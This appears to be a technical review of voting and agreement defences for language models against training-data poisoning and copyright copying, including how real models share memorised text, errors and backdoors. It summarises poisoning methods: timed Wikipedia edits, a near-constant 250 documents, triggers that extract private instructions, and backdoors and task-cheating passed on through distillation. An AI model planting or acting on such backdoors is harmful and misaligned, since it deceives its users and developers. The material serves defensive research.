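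One suggested use of collective guarantees is for conversations, because an attacker may have to keep a false answer going when the user asks "Are you sure?". This argument is weaker when a single harmful reply can cause damage. The calculation also treats the prompts as fixed, but in a conversation a changed first reply becomes part of the next prompt.

### Choosing tools with 500 models

The largest experiment tested whether an attacker could make an AI agent call the wrong external tool. Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 training examples covering 150 tools into 500 shards of 100. They fine-tuned a copy of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, which has about a billion parameters, on each shard. In one version of the experiment they adapted all the layers, and in the other only the last three.

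| System | Correct tool | Median number of changes tolerated | Response time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no fine-tuning | 40% | – | 0.3 seconds |
| 500 models, last three layers | 54% | 163 | about 25 seconds |
| 500 models, all layers | 67% | 249 | 150 seconds |

The 249 changes are about 0.5% of the training set, the paper's headline figure. If an example's shard depends on its content, the limit for replaced examples is about half as high. Running all the models in parallel would return the response time to about 0.3 seconds but require far more hardware. The comparison leaves out a single model fine-tuned on all 50,000 examples, so it doesn't show how much splitting the training set reduces accuracy.

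The median of 249 may also be too high. Every other tool counted as a harmful output, so a correct median of 249 would mean that nearly all 500 models chose the same tool on at least half of the test prompts. This is possible, because the models all start from the same base model and each is trained on only 100 examples, but it is a lot of agreement for a system that is wrong a third of the time. If the experiment used the formula as printed, the figure could be much too high. For 500 votes split 260 to 240, the formula gives 250, although moving 11 votes changes the result.

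A high limit also doesn't mean the answer is right. If fine-tuning had no effect, every model would give the same answer, and the guarantee would be as strong as possible.

### Preference training with 20 models

The second set of experiments used preference training, in which a model learns which of two responses people prefer. Ghitu and Wicker divided a public dataset about helpful and harmless answers into 20 shards. They ran the experiment with each of three base models: OLMo-1B, Gemma2-2B and Qwen1.5-4B.

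The best stability results use the two-round vote from *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023). In the second round, every model votes for whichever of the top two options it ranks higher. Suppose the first round gives "Sorry" 45 votes, "I" 40 and "Sure" 15. A plain vote tolerates only 2 changed votes. If all 15 "Sure" models rank "Sorry" above "I", the run-off ends 60 to 40 and the system tolerates 9. Eliminating "Sorry" in the first round would take more changes here.

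The table gives the range over the three base models. The harmful targets came from responses in the dataset that were helpful but unsafe.

| Poisoned examples | First token cannot change, plain vote | First token cannot change, run-off | Average length that cannot change, run-off | Harmful first token blocked, single prompt | Harmful first token blocked, batch of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86–95% | 100% | 8.0–8.3 tokens | 100% | 100% |
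| 5 | 45–70% | 91–96% | 3.2–4.5 tokens | 96–99% | 100% |
| 7 | 27–59% | 73–85% | 1.7–2.7 tokens | 66–83% | 99–100% |
| 9 | 10–46% | 42–62% | 0.8–1.3 tokens | 26–55% | 93–99% |

The paper's claim of stability over eight tokens therefore applies to one poisoned example. Eight tokens are about six words, so most of an ordinary answer has no guarantee even against a single poisoned example.

The guarantee of over 90% validity with nine poisoned examples applies only to batches. If an attacker tries to corrupt 100 prompts at once, at least about 93 of them stay safe. If the attacker targets one particular prompt, only the single-prompt guarantee applies, and it covers just 26% to 55% of prompts. With 20 shards, no guarantee could extend much beyond nine poisoned examples.

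Ghitu and Wicker also tested longer harmful responses by giving the models the beginning of each one and checking whether an attacker could force the next harmful token. With one poisoned example, the single-prompt guarantee covered 20 to 25 tokens on average. With nine poisoned examples, it covered 8 or 9 tokens, while the collective guarantee still covered 21 to 23.

They report no accuracy or response times for these 20-model systems. Each model received 250 training steps, compared with 5,000 for a single model trained on all the data, so the total training was the same.

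### A real attack on the same models

The last experiment used an actual poisoning attack. The researchers altered 10% of the preference data to make the models mention a certain subject, such as Tesla or immigration, whenever a prompt ended with "What do you think?". They measured how much more often the subject appeared than with a clean model.

For OLMo-1B and Tesla, at a temperature of 0.8, the attack succeeded 48.9% of the time against a single model and 5.7% against the vote. For Qwen1.5-4B and immigration, the rate fell from 40.5% to 2.9%. These were among the attack's best results. Against a single Gemma2-2B model, it succeeded between 1.3% and 13.3% of the time. Voting reduced the attack's success rate in all 24 comparisons, to at most 5.8%.

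The proof doesn't explain this result, because with 10% of the data poisoned, almost certainly every shard contains poisoned examples, and the guarantee for 20 shards tolerates far fewer poisoned shards than that. Voting probably helps because it suppresses a word that each model produces only some of the time. But each shard's model also had only a twentieth of the training steps, so it may have learned the backdoor less well. Comparing against a single model trained for 250 steps would have distinguished these two explanations.

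### Poison that the count leaves out

In both sets of experiments, all the shard models start from the same pretrained model. If that model contains a backdoor, every shard model inherits it. The models may then vote unanimously for the harmful output, and the guarantee will make that output look very hard to change. Ghitu and Wicker limit their claims about preference training to attacks on the preference data. This is a serious restriction because a small number of poisoned documents can be enough to plant a backdoor during pretraining. To cover such an attack, a developer would have to pretrain a separate model on each shard, which would be extremely expensive with 500 shards.

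Counting examples also works poorly when one supplier provides many of them. A vendor who contributes 1% of the 50,000 tool examples controls 500, which hashing could spread over most of the 500 shards. Narang and colleagues make this objection and instead train one model on each supplier's data, so what matters is the number of bad suppliers. One attacker posing as several suppliers would still defeat this method.

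For each token, the *quorum* rule takes the q-th largest of the models' probabilities, then rescales. In one test, three of four models had learned to end their answers with a joke. Requiring all four to agree produced no jokes in 128 answers, while q = 3 produced 104. With the models trained on medical advice, q = 3 gave 1 bad answer in 80 when one of the four had learned from bad advice, 13 when two had, and 36 when three had. A lower q preserves more of what the models learned, but it also takes fewer bad suppliers to get a harmful behaviour through.

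*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that a vote also protects against backdoor triggers, under the extra assumption that the trigger would not work on models trained without poison. The paper discusses classifiers, but the same reasoning applies to each token of a text. Suppose an operator believes that at most k examples are poisoned and sees the top token lead by at least 2k + 1 votes on a live prompt. Models trained on the clean data would then have chosen the same token, even if the prompt contains a trigger. The operator could abstain whenever the lead is smaller. Validity cannot serve as a live check in this way, because it starts from the votes of clean models and the operator's models may be poisoned.

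The same idea works for documents that a system looks up while answering. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, which divides the retrieved passages into separate groups, gets a response from each and combines the responses so that a few malicious passages have limited influence. On one set of news questions, it answered 71% correctly without an attack and guaranteed correct answers to 38% under attack. It also reduced the success rate of two kinds of real attack from over 90% to about 10%.

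## How a model can meet the definition and still copy

The event bound limits what a system returns for one prompt, but people send many prompts and often know something about the works in the training data. Cohen uses these two facts to prove that a near access-free model can still reproduce its training data word for word. One proof uses a single prompt that describes a work's ideas, and the other uses many prompts that each release a few bits.

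### One prompt built from a work's ideas

Copyright protects the way a work expresses its ideas, but not the ideas themselves, so anyone may describe a book's theme or plot. Cohen, who credits the observation to Thomas Steinke, constructs a training method that lets such a description retrieve the book:

1. Train an ordinary language model that gives every possible text some probability above zero, however small.
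2. Make a table that lists each training work under a description of its ideas.
3. When a prompt matches a description in the table, return the work listed there. Otherwise, let the ordinary model answer.

Suppose a developer uses this method on two shards and combines the models with CP-Δ, which takes the smaller of the two probabilities for each output and rescales. Only the first shard contains Dr. Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!*, and a user asks for rhyming advice about getting through life. Model 1's table contains the description, so the model gives the book a probability of 1 and every other text zero. Model 2 has no such entry and gives the book a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The smaller probability is therefore 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ for the book and zero for everything else. Rescaling raises the book's probability to 1, so the system copies it every time.

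This doesn't contradict the theorem about CP-Δ. The two models' overlap on this prompt is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so the limit kₓ is 1,000 bits. The theorem therefore limits the probability of the copied text to at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ × 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ = 1, which is true of any probability.

The copying happens because CP-Δ must always return an output. The keep-or-abstain rule would return the book with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and otherwise return nothing. Cohen notes that CP-k, which retries after each rejection, can run forever on a model like this.

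Cohen also states a more general version for works that share the same ideas, but it seems to need an extra condition. If each shard has a different work under the same description, the two models have no output in common, so CP-Δ is undefined.

### Many prompts that each release a little

A small fixed limit k for all prompts would rule out the table construction, but Cohen's other construction satisfies such a limit, however small. Its safe model returns random bits for every prompt, so it cannot have learned anything from a protected work. The other model stores the whole training set as a string of bits and treats each prompt as a position in that string.

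If k is a whole number, the model returns the k bits that start at that position. The safe model would produce the same bits with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so the ratio is 2ᵏ, the most the definition allows. If k is less than 1, the model returns one bit, which is correct with probability 2ᵏ/2 instead of one half. The user repeats the prompt and takes the majority answer.

A 50-token passage has about 200 characters, or 1,600 bits at 8 bits per character. The table shows how many prompts a user needs to recover it, with a 99% chance of getting every bit right when k is below 1:

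| Limit per prompt | Chance that an answer is correct | Prompts for the whole passage |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 100% | 160 |
| 1 bit | 100% | 1,600 |
| 0.1 bits | 53.6% | about 6 million |
| 0.01 bits | 50.3% | about 630 million |

When k is below 1 bit, reducing it by a factor of ten multiplies the number of prompts needed for copying by about a hundred. A low k can therefore make copying impractical, especially if the operator also limits how many prompts each user may send.

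A limit of k bits per answer allows a series of n answers to be up to 2ⁿᵏ times as likely as under the safe model. A user can exploit this by assembling a copy from pieces that are each fairly likely under the safe model. Repeatedly trying to get a complete copy in one answer gains little, because such tiny chances add up slowly. Vijayavallabh's median 50-token passage has a surprisal of 231 bits, or about 4.6 bits per token. With k = 10, the chance that a single answer contains the whole passage is at most 2⁻²²¹, but the same limit allows 25 successive answers to release all of it, with each containing two tokens with certainty.

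The keep-or-abstain rule has k = 0, so the factor stays at 1 no matter how many answers the user collects. The user might still learn something from which prompts the system refuses, as with consensus sampling.

Google Books raised a similar problem, as Elkin-Koren and colleagues describe. Authors argued that readers could piece together whole books from the short snippets in its search results. The court rejected the claim because Google had limited the number of snippets and blocked some pages.

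Both of Cohen's constructions are artificial, although Cohen notes that realistic text with the data hidden in it could replace the random bits. Cohen also accepts that near access-freeness may give useful protection in many natural settings. Still, the proofs show that an auditor cannot conclude that a model is safe just because it meets the definition.

Some evidence comes from less artificial models. *VA3* (Li, Shen and Kawaguchi, 2023) showed that repeated requests greatly increase the chance of obtaining a copy from an image generator with this kind of protection. Cohen cites increases from 0.40% to 13.64% in one test and from 8.52% to 77.36% in another. The single-request rates are more worrying, because the prompts were a few words long and contained nothing that copyright protects. However, the researchers fixed the share of images that passed the check instead of fixing k, so the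 CP-k theorem does not directly apply to the system they tested. The underlying model had also trained repeatedly on the target image, which makes copying more likely.

### Blameless users and the clean room

Cohen calls a training method *tainted* if some fixed procedure, given only the ideas of one work in the training set, can copy from that set more than 99% of the time, whatever the set contains. Whoever runs the procedure cannot be at fault, because nobody knows the contents of every possible training set. Cohen argues that a definition of copyright protection should exclude tainted methods, but near access-freeness does not.

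No definition can prevent all copying, since a user can always paste in a protected text and ask for it back. Cohen therefore aims to protect only *blameless* users, who do not cause the copying themselves. The test for blame comes from clean-room design, a practice in reverse engineering. A team builds its own version of a product from the specifications without ever seeing the original, so any similarity between the two is a coincidence.

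The definition imagines the same arrangement for a model and its user:

1. Choose a protected work and remove everything that stems from it from the training data, including copies, adaptations and parodies.
2. Train the model on the remaining data, and let the user send it any number of prompts and produce a finished work.
3. Find the probability that the finished work is substantially similar to the chosen work, or to any other protected work that the original training data gave no access to.

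The user is *β-blameless* if this probability is at most β for every protected work, whatever the user already knows. A training method is *(κ, β)-clean* if every β-blameless user has a probability of at most κ of copying any protected work with the real model.

A user who pastes in a song and asks for it back is not blameless, because they would also copy it in the clean room. But a user who asks for rhyming advice about life would almost never reproduce Dr. Seuss's book there, so a clean training method has to protect them. The definition applies to the finished work, so it also covers a copy assembled from many answers. Cohen proves that the definition excludes tainted methods if the same ideas can be expressed in enough different ways.

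Cohen guesses that a conscientious user could achieve a β of about 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁹, but not even the user can check this. People know many protected works well and might echo them without noticing. Cohen admits to having no good argument that users can avoid this, but writes, "I can't shake the belief that I could do it."

### The theorem about differential privacy

Differential privacy is one way to meet the definition. A training method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if adding or removing one training item can raise the probability of any outcome from p to at most e^ε·p + δ. An outcome can be anything that someone later does with the model.

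The theorem also requires a *golden* dataset, in which no more than one item stems from any given protected work. Such a dataset could include the cover of the Beatles' album *Abbey Road* or one parody of it, but not both. The *Mona Lisa* is out of copyright, so the dataset could include any number of parodies of it, provided they do not borrow from each other.

*Claim.* Suppose that training is (ε, δ)-differentially private, and that the dataset is golden and gives access to N protected works. Then a β-blameless user copies with probability at most

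κ = (e^ε × N + 1) × β + N × δ

*Proof.* Removing everything that stems from one protected work removes at most one item from a golden dataset. The real chance of copying that work is therefore at most e^ε times the clean-room chance, plus δ, which is at most e^ε × β + δ. Summing this over the N works gives at most N(e^ε × β + δ). The remaining β in the total covers the protected works that the dataset gives no access to.

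The limit does not grow with the number of prompts, because differential privacy restricts the trained model itself.

Cohen gives an example with ε = 5 and N = 200,000. A novelist such as Stephen King might accept a one-in-a-billion risk of copying, while someone writing a wedding toast might accept one in ten. The paper states that they need a β of about 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻⁶, respectively. These figures appear to be wrong, because the formula gives about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ and 3 × 10⁻⁹. The table shows the limit on copying for several settings, leaving out the δ term:

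| ε | Protected works | Limit if β = 10⁻⁶ | Limit if β = 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200,000 | none | 3% |
| 5 | 10,000 | none | 0.15% |
| 2 | 200,000 | none | 0.15% |
| 2 | 10,000 | 7% | 0.007% |

The true risk is probably lower, because the proof assumes that the user might copy any of the N works. A photorealistic picture of a bird, for example, will never resemble the Cat in the Hat. Counting only the works that share the user's ideas would reduce N considerably, but would require further assumptions about which works can resemble each other.

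### Whether developers can meet the conditions

Making a golden dataset is much harder than removing duplicates, because someone has to judge which works borrow protected expression from which others. Licences do not solve this, since a model could learn a song from several licensed adaptations and then copy the original without permission. Cohen thinks a golden dataset of tens of thousands of items is feasible but expensive, and that one large enough to pretrain a general-purpose model is "hopeless".

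Fine-tuning needs far less data, but differentially private fine-tuning does nothing about works that the base model has already memorised. Google researchers make this point in *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), which describes a billion-parameter model that they pretrained with differential privacy. When they gave it the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples, it never reproduced the next 50, even approximately. But training this way made the model much less capable. It answered 11% of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 40% for an ordinary Gemma model of the same size. The researchers compare its overall performance to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier.

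VaultGemma's guarantee, with ε = 2 and δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, does not meet Cohen's conditions. It covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens at a time, but the training data could include the same document up to seven times. For a passage that appears in seven sequences, the factor e^ε rises from about 7 to 1.2 million. The dataset's 13 trillion tokens also fill about 12.7 billion sequences. If each came from a different protected work, N × δ alone would be about 1.4, and Cohen's theorem would give no limit. The tests nevertheless found no memorisation.

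Cohen suggests a simpler rule for deciding who should pay when copying occurs. The provider would pay if the copied work appeared too often in the training data, which experts could check without judging whether the user was blameless.

### Whether privacy is the right standard

Vyas and colleagues distinguish copyright from privacy. A model that reveals someone's medical diagnosis violates that person's privacy whatever words it uses, whereas copyright protects only the form of expression. A few leaked bits can be enough to reveal a private fact but not to infringe copyright. Vyas and colleagues leave the choice of safe model and of k to whoever applies their definition, and they say it is an open question how far courts will accept the approach.

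Elkin-Koren and colleagues argue that near access-freeness and differential privacy still wrongly aim to limit the influence of each protected work on the output. Copyright law often encourages such influence. In Campbell v. Acuff-Rose (1994), the Supreme Court held that a rap parody of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman" could be fair use, although it took a good deal from the original.

Elkin-Koren and colleagues show that letting the song's safe model learn from the song, but only in permitted ways, is not enough to allow such parodies, because the system must also stay close to the safe models for other works. Suppose the song's safe model produces the parody with probability one in a hundred, while another work's safe model, which was not trained on the song, produces it with probability one in a billion. With k = 10, the system can produce it with probability at most about one in a million.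 The problem is worst when there are only two shards. If each safe model were instead trained on everything except one work, the safe models for all the other works would have been trained on the song.

Cohen agrees that copyright cannot be reduced to privacy, but calls that argument a "straw man" because neither Cohen nor Vyas and colleagues propose to replace copyright law with a formula. Cohen is looking for conditions sufficient to prevent copying. The theorem requires a golden dataset because conditions that are too lenient fail completely, while overly strict ones can be improved later.

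The two sides therefore disagree less than it seems. A developer may reasonably choose a system that blocks some lawful outputs, as long as nobody treats the blocked outputs as illegal. But at least one paper gives grounds for the critics' concern. *Copyright Infringement Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Differential Privacy* (2025) defines a model as infringing a work if including the work in the training data makes relevant outputs much more likely, and that definition could count a lawful parody as infringement.

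Cohen also agrees that near access-freeness would not work as a legal defence, because the real model did have access to the work. Cohen quotes Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann's point that a defendant cannot escape liability by showing that they would have copied the work from somewhere else. Near access-freeness can help only by making similar outputs rare.

Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues argue in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) that memorisation is neither necessary nor sufficient for infringement, and that evaluations should examine outputs instead. One question they propose is whether similar outputs would arise without access to the original work. Vyas and colleagues make a similar comparison, but Haviv and colleagues treat it as one piece of evidence among several.

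In *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI*, Liang and Lu (2026) propose that an output should infringe a work if a system could not have generated it without that work. They acknowledge that this test is stricter than current law in some cases and looser in others. An imitation of Cormac McCarthy's style could infringe without copying a sentence, while a close copy could be permissible if the system could have produced it from other works. The test treats outputs as either possible or impossible, so applying it to a language model that gives every text some probability would require a threshold, which brings back the question of how to choose k.

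### Substantial similarity, fair use and the model itself

None of these guarantees determines which outputs are substantially similar to a work. *Formalizing Human Ingenuity* (Scheffler, Tromer and Varia, 2022) proposes measuring similarity by how much easier the new work is to produce with access to the original. Elkin-Koren and colleagues object that this measure does not separate protected expression from ideas.

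The guarantees are easiest to apply to works with what lawyers call thin protection. A news article that mainly reports facts is protected only against near-verbatim copying, which a safe model would almost never do by chance. A novel with well-developed characters has thick protection, so even a heavily reworded version may infringe. Haviv and colleagues show generated pictures of Super Mario that, as far as they know, are not in any training data but are clearly the same character. If one picture of Mario were left out of a safe model's training data, the model would still be trained on many others, so its own risk of copying the character would be high and near access-freeness would permit the copying.

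Fair use depends on facts that a model's probabilities do not include. US courts consider the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market. The same paragraph might be lawful in a book review and unlawful in a competing edition. Vyas and colleagues leave fair use out of their definition, which makes it stricter than the law. Haviv and colleagues reported in February 2026 that no court had yet ruled decisively on whether a model's outputs infringe, largely because plaintiffs had not produced enough evidence of infringing outputs.

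Definitions based on outputs also leave open whether the model itself is an illegal copy. In GEMA v. OpenAI, a German court treated memorised works as copies inside the model. Haviv and colleagues disagree. They compare a model to an encrypted file whose key nobody has, which contains all the information in a work but arguably isn't a copy of it. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) describes the legal consequences if a model does contain copies in the legal sense. The model itself would infringe, even if its outputs never did. Damages could be higher for developers who release their models for download, and plaintiffs in numerous cases have asked courts to order the destruction of the models.

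## How independent real language models are

Cohen's proofs rely on gaps in a definition. Agreement can also fail in a more ordinary way, when the same text, mistake or tampering has reached every model in the group. The theorems still hold in that case, but the bound they give is a multiple of a risk that is no longer small.

The event bounds hold even when the models' failures are related, because they require only that one model, or s of them, have a low risk. Independence matters when an operator judges how likely the group is to contain that many low-risk models. Suppose each of three models has a 10% chance of carrying a certain backdoor. If these chances are independent, all three carry it in 0.1% of cases. If half of each model's 10% comes from a single event that affects all of them, such as poisoned text on a website that every developer copies, all three carry it in about 5% of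 cases, which is 50 times as often.

### One passage under two models

Suppose model A has memorised a 50-token passage and gives each correct token a probability of 0.9. It then writes the whole passage with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The keep-or-abstain rule returns the passage with the smaller of the two models' probabilities, so the result depends on model B:

| Model B's knowledge of the passage | B's probability for each token | Chance that the system returns the passage |
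|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 8 × 10⁻³¹ |
| Slight | 0.5 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Considerable | 0.8 | 1 in 70,000 |
| The same as A's | 0.9 | 1 in 194 |

In the last row, the system copies exactly as often as model A would alone. The rate in the third row is also a problem for a large service, since a million such prompts would produce about 14 copies.

A system that always answers can do worse than either model. CP-Δ, for example, takes the smaller of the two models' probabilities for each answer and divides it by their overlap. If the models overlap by only 1% on whole answers and both have memorised the same passage, the system returns that passage 51% of the time. Wordings that only one model is likely to produce get little weight, so the memorised passage makes up much of what is left.

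### Books that several models have memorised

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens with real books. They tested 14 open models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers are known to have used. For each book, they slid a 100-token window forward ten characters at a time, gave the model the first 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50. They counted a passage as extracted if this probability was at least 0.1%.

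Most models had memorised little of most books. The exceptions tended to be the same popular titles, such as *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984*. Most of the models had hardly memorised *Beloved*, but the seven largest, which came from Meta, Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had all memorised the same passages in two parts of the book. These passages contain famous quotations that many websites repeat.

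Requiring two models to agree would still have blocked much of the memorised text. By this measure, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 49% of *The Alchemist*, Qwen 2.5 72B about 6% and DeepSeek V1 67B about 4%. The keep-or-abstain rule returns a passage at least once in a thousand attempts only if each model alone would return it at least that often, so pairing Llama with DeepSeek would leave at most about 4% of the book exposed at that rate.

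Two models can also train on the same book without both memorising it. Llama 3.1 70B and the smaller Pythia 12B were both trained on Books3. Llama gave 75% of *Harry Potter* a probability of at least 10%, while Pythia gave only 0.1% of the book a probability that high. A small model can therefore be a fairly good reference for a book it was trained on, but only a measurement like this one would show whether it is.

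The opposite case is Phi 4, a Microsoft model whose training data excluded whole books under copyright. It still reproduced text from four places in Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. These included passages from the King James Bible and a line from a 2004 speech by Barack Obama, which Coates quotes and Phi 4 had almost certainly learned elsewhere. Excluding a book from the training data therefore doesn't exclude text that also appears in other sources.

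Deduplication has the same weakness. Developers usually compare whole documents or search for long identical runs of text. A 1,000-word review that quotes 37 words of a novel is more than 96% different from anything in the novel, so comparing documents will not link the two. A search for identical runs can find the quotation unless it is short or has different punctuation, but it cannot find a translation. A model trained only on a French edition might never produce the English wording, but it could reproduce the characters and scenes, which may be enough to infringe the novel's copyright. Dividing the data into m + 1 shards therefore doesn't help if developers can't count how many times the novel appears in these forms.

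### Programs written separately

Software engineers have tested a similar assumption of independence. Safety-critical systems sometimes run several versions of a program, written by separate teams, and vote on the output. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986) had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program from one specification. The program used simulated radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

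They ran each version on a million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs, which was far more than independent failures would produce. The programmers had worked separately, but some parts of the problem were hard for everyone, and different people made equivalent mistakes there.

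### Wrong answers in common

Language models have much more in common than those students, since their developers draw on the same web. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at questions that two models both got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong option. They used results from two public leaderboards:

| | HuggingFace | Helm |
|---|---|---|
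| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer, average pair | 42% | 60% |
| Same wrong answer, if guessing at random | 13% | 33% |

Every pair of models on HuggingFace and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more than random guessing would predict. That baseline is easy to exceed, though, because question writers include tempting wrong options that even two unrelated people would often both choose.

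The researchers then estimated which factors make two models more likely to agree on their errors. On Helm, models from the same company did so about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs. Accuracy had a larger effect, with the estimated rate of agreement rising from 60% to about 74% if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On HuggingFace, where more is known about how the models were built, a shared company added about 7 points and a shared architecture about 8, while the same increase in accuracy added about 5. An operator who buys models from several companies therefore gets some extra variety, but possibly not much.

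On Helm, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models, but agreement this high suggests a common origin that the developers have not disclosed. An operator could measure this agreement before relying on two models, although a low figure would not rule out a shared backdoor that the test questions never trigger.

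Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that takes the models' probabilities into account. For each question, they multiplied the two models' probabilities for each option and added up the results. This gives the chance that both models would pick the same option if each drew one at random, which is the "jinx" that consensus sampling starts from. They then corrected for accuracy:

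similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracy would agree. Suppose two models each give the correct option an average probability of 0.6 on questions with four options. Unrelated models would agree on the correct option 36% of the time and on a wrong one 5% of the time, for a total of 41%. If the observed agreement is 60%, the similarity is 0.32. A score of 0 means that the models agree only as often as unrelated models with the same accuracy would.

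The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. Models in the more accurate groups made clearly more similar errors on both sets of questions. Harder questions explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

Both studies measure how alike the models' mistakes are, and better models make fewer mistakes, so the results do not mean that an agreement check accepts more wrong answers when the models are better. Two models that are each wrong on 5% of questions cannot agree on a wrong answer more than 5% of the time. But as models improve, a second model catches a smaller share of the mistakes that remain. Errors in a test's answer key would also exaggerate this trend, because accurate models would agree on the right answer and the test would mark them both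 wrong.

### Similar ideas in different words

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied longer answers in *Artificial Hivemind*. They tested more than 70 models, 25 of which they report in detail, and collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests. They scored the similarity of each pair of responses with an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for responses to unrelated requests. Some wording matched exactly, as when DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both began a product description with "Elevate your iPhone with our". They warn that a group of models may not be truly diverse if the models share training data and methods.

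Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two sensible answers to one request will look alike on this scale. When they compared answers expressing different ideas, the median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, about the lower end of the original range. Some of the effect remained, because answers to the same request scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as answers with different ideas. In their own test with 15 models, 80.5% of metaphors about time compared it to a river. But people have used that metaphor since antiquity, and neither paper measured how often people choose it today.

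Models can also express similar meanings with little overlap in their output probabilities. Two models may both compare time to a river, yet assign tiny probabilities to each other's exact sentences. Models can therefore share faults but still rarely agree on a long answer. The system is most likely to return a shared fault when the answer is short. If two models both assign a probability of 0.8 to the wrong dose of a drug, the keep-or-abstain rule returns that dose 80% of the time. The system will probably abstain on a full page of advice, whether or not it contains the same mistake.

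### Poison that reaches several developers

To get a backdoor past consensus sampling, an attacker has to plant it in more than k − s of the models. Even if the models come from competing companies, an attacker can reach all of them through public text. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* that Wikipedia is in virtually every developer's training data, often with extra weight. They cite an estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia by making edits just before the site publishes its regular downloadable copies.

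Zhang and colleagues trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on data in which 0.1% of the text was poisoned. They assumed an attacker who knows nothing about a model's architecture, tokeniser or later training. Three of the four attacks still worked after ordinary safety training. One used a trigger to make the model repeat its private instructions. Another made the model favour a certain product or state a falsehood, without any trigger. The fourth attack, meant to switch off the model's refusals, failed. Because the poison did not depend on a model's details, the same documents could affect several developers' models.

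The amount of poison needed may also be much smaller. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens.

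If an attack's success depends on the number of documents rather than their share of the data, splitting the data gives only modest protection. An attacker who posts 500 documents can expect about 250 to land in each of two shards. With ten shards, 2,500 documents would be enough to put about 250 in each, and that is still a small number to generate automatically. Deduplication would probably not group the documents together, because each one in the experiment began with different ordinary text and ended with different random tokens, so they shared almost nothing except the trigger.

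The agreement rule could even accept the gibberish, because it requires only that the models give an output similar probabilities. Each particular string of random tokens is extremely improbable, but two models with the same backdoor may give it similar probabilities.

These experiments mostly used a simple attack that is easy to measure. The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, but nobody has shown that 250 web pages can plant a subtle flaw in a leading model. Further training on clean data also weakened one of the backdoors. The argument that an attacker would have to poison every developer's training data is still weak when all the developers use the same web pages.

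### Models that learn from other models

Models can also share a fault because they derive from the same earlier model. The most obvious case is a group of models fine-tuned from one base model. A shared base model weakens the certificates for shard models in the same way. A less obvious case is distillation, in which a developer trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model.

Filtering the teacher's outputs may not be enough to keep a fault out of the student. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiment, in which Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats, then had it continue lists of numbers. The lists never mentioned cats, but a student trained on them sometimes began to name cats as its favourite animal. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that such training can also pass on a backdoor and a tendency to cheat on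 tasks, although the effect depends heavily on the set-up.

The effect is strongest when teacher and student have the same base model. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) used a million lists of numbers generated by a Qwen model that had been told to love cats. After training on these lists, a student built on the same Qwen model named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. A Llama student trained on the same lists named cats in only a few percent of its answers, up from none of 1,000 before training.

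*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) separates the kinds of ancestry two models can share. It uses versions of Pythia with 160 million parameters, all trained on the same collection of text. The table shows how often a student's preference for the chosen animal exceeded every comparison student's, and the typical rise in those cases.

| Shared by teacher and student | Students above every comparison student | Median rise among those students |
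|---|---|---|
| The same base model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

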